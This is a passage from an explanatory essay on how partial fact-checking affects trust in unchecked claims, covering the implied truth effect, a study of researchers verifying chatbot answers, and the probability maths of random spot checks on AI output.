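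### Whether checks raise trust in unchecked claims

The students' label covered all of the material, but when only some claims are marked, readers also have to interpret the missing marks. In their headline experiments, Pennycook and colleagues used the term *implied truth effect* for people's increased belief in unmarked falsehoods when others carry warnings. In their sharing experiment, conspicuous "FALSE" stamps on some headlines made people 6.4 percentage points more willing to share the false headlines that had no stamp.

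Their other experiment, with 5,271 people, found a much smaller effect. Participants rated the accuracy of headlines on a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate). False headlines averaged 0.220 when there were no warnings. When half of them carried a less noticeable line saying that fact-checkers disputed them, the marked ones averaged 0.187 and the unmarked ones 0.229.

Whether such warnings help overall depends on coverage. Let *c* be the share of false headlines that carry a warning, *w* the fall in belief in those headlines and *i* the rise in belief in the unmarked ones. Warnings reduce belief in false headlines on average when

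$$c\,w > (1-c)\,i, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \frac{i}{w+i}.$$

The threshold is about 21% in the accuracy experiment and, by the same calculation, about 32% in the sharing experiment. Pennycook and colleagues put the sharing threshold at roughly a third.

This calculation assumes that people trust unmarked headlines just as much when fact-checkers cover very little. A rational reader wouldn't. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a probability *p* of being true and believes that fact-checkers review a share *k* of all headlines, make no mistakes and mark every falsehood they find. The probability that an unmarked headline is true is then

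$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-k)}.$$

If *p* is 50%, this gives 80% when *k* is three quarters but only 53% when *k* is a tenth. Sparse checking should therefore raise readers' trust very little, and is dangerous mainly when they overestimate how much someone has checked.

Some people do seem to overestimate how much has been checked. In the accuracy experiment, 21.5% of those asked thought that fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines. In the sharing experiment, 38.3% thought so, but they had good reason. The instructions said that fact-checkers had reviewed 75% of the headlines, which implies that 12 of the 20 unmarked ones had passed a check. When true headlines also carried marks, the share who thought so fell to 16.0%.

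Later evidence on the implied truth effect is mixed. Clayton and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found that "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags lowered belief in the headlines that carried them but did not change belief in unlabelled ones. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that warnings reduce belief in misinformation and its spread. Their review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reaches the same conclusion. But the 21 experiments labelled a high proportion of the false posts, so they are a poor test of what happens when few are labelled, which is when an implied truth effect would do the most harm.

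The effect therefore appears in some settings but not others, and its size varies. All of these experiments used news posts or headlines, which people judge quickly and often have political feelings about. The claims in an AI answer, however, come from one source and often support one another, so a correct claim may be stronger evidence about the claims next to it.

### How people check AI answers

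The closest evidence on AI answers comes from *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026), an observational study of 16 academic researchers using chatbots for tasks they had already planned. The participants learned only afterwards that the study was about verification.

One participant had received inaccurate quotations from a chatbot before, so they searched a paper for a quotation the chatbot had just given them. They found the quotation's two parts in separate sentences of the same paragraph, decided that it was correct and accepted the next two quotations without checking them. This is how trust would spread from checked claims to unchecked ones, although one person's behaviour can't show how often it happens.

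Another participant discarded a paper because of a wrong label. The research tool Consensus labeled the paper a systematic review, which the participant didn't want, while its chatbot, ConsensusGPT, called it a study. The participant distrusted the chatbot and believed the label. A false label can therefore lead people to reject good material as well as accept bad material.

People didn't always use the checking tools they had. Two participants used Gemini, and neither tried its double-check function. Nine of the 16 said they did not trust language models, but several put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. References in a proper academic format reassured one participant but made another, who had seen invented ones before, suspicious. Past errors and the importance of the task seemed to affect checking at least as much as the presence of sources did.

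Limited effort is another likely reason. In *PA-User*, Zerhoudi (2026) simulated people reading a mixture of human and AI answers. When their effort was limited, the simulated users verified 34.5% of the answers, compared with 70.2% without a limit. Zerhoudi wrote the limit into the program, so the result doesn't show what real people do.

A direct test would give people the same AI answers with none, some or most of the claims marked as checked, and record how often they opened the sources for the unmarked claims. Some of the unmarked claims would need to be false, to show whether any change in checking led people to accept more errors.

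### Random spot checks

Readers who can't check everything can test a few items chosen at random. Suppose a document has to meet ten requirements and violates one of them. A reader who tests three different requirements misses the error with probability

$$\frac{9}{10} \times \frac{8}{9} \times \frac{7}{8} = 70\%.$$

Spot checks are much better at finding widespread problems than a single fault.

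| Requirements tested, out of ten | Chance of missing one violation | Chance of finding none of three violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 29% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% |
| 8 | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how many passed checks a person needs before accepting an AI's claim. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser writes a complete list of requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks one at random in each round. If the schedule violates one of ten requirements, three checks miss the violation 73% of the time, rather than 70%, because the same requirement can be drawn more than once. To keep the chance of accepting this faulty schedule below 5%, the organiser needs 29 passes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. Testing all ten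 requirements would be easier, so random draws are more useful when the list is long and a bad document would violate many items.

The guarantee holds however persuasively the AI defends the schedule, because the AI can't influence which requirement comes up or what the records contain. The organiser can also follow up on suspicions, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random. If half the checks are random and the rest find nothing, the number of passes needed rises to 59.

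Human mistakes weaken the guarantee. If the organiser carries out 98% of checks correctly, they need 30 rounds to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule under the same 5% limit. Because a single failed check leads to rejection, they could wrongly reject a perfect schedule up to 45% of the time over those 30 rounds.

A spot check can miss a whole type of error if the list it samples from is incomplete. A doctor who checks random sentences from an AI-written note against the transcript can find wrong doses and invented facts, but never omissions, because omitted facts aren't in the note. To find omissions, the doctor has to pick facts from the transcript and look for them in the note.

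How much a few passes should raise trust in the untested items depends on how errors arise. Suppose a schedule with ten requirements has a 30% chance of containing exactly one violation and otherwise contains none. After three requirements pass, the chance that the schedule is faulty falls to 23%. But the chance that any given untested requirement is violated rises slightly, from 3.0% to 3.3%, because any violation must now be among the remaining seven.

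The result is different if errors have a common cause. Suppose half of all study guides come from a careful process that makes no mistakes, and half from a careless one that gets 30% of items wrong. Before any checks, each item has a 15% chance of being wrong. After three randomly chosen items pass, the chance for each untested item falls to about 8%, because the guide probably came from the careful process.

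AI scribes' errors have different causes. Fox and colleagues counted errors in three products, and one repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had told the patient, probably because of the format of its notes. A reader who found the doses in those notes correct would have had little reason to think the diagnosis was there.
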